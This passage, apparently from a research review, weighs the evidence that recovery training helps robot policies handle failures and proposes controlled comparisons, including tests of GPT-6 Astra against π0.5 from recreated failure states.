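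The evidence for recovery training is better controlled but narrower. Chen and colleagues' experiment on repaired actions and Xiao and colleagues' matched comparison both found clear gains, but they tested the robot on tasks it had practised. They therefore show that recovery training works where the training data is relevant. Whether it prepares a robot for a kind of failure it has never encountered is still largely untested.

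None of these studies has made a direct comparison, which would need four versions of one policy, with and without broad pretraining and with and without recoveries in the training data. The versions without recoveries would get the same amount of ordinary demonstrations instead. All four would be tested from the same natural failures, including kinds of failure and tasks that none of them had trained on.

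Even a smaller test would be informative. Li and colleagues can recreate each failure for any policy, so they could run GPT-6 Astra from the same states as π0.5 and a version of π0.5 trained on recoveries. The test should count completed tasks, and GPT-6 Astra should not do the grading. The researchers should run it both with the simulator paused between decisions and with it running continuously, because a model may choose the right recovery but act too late.
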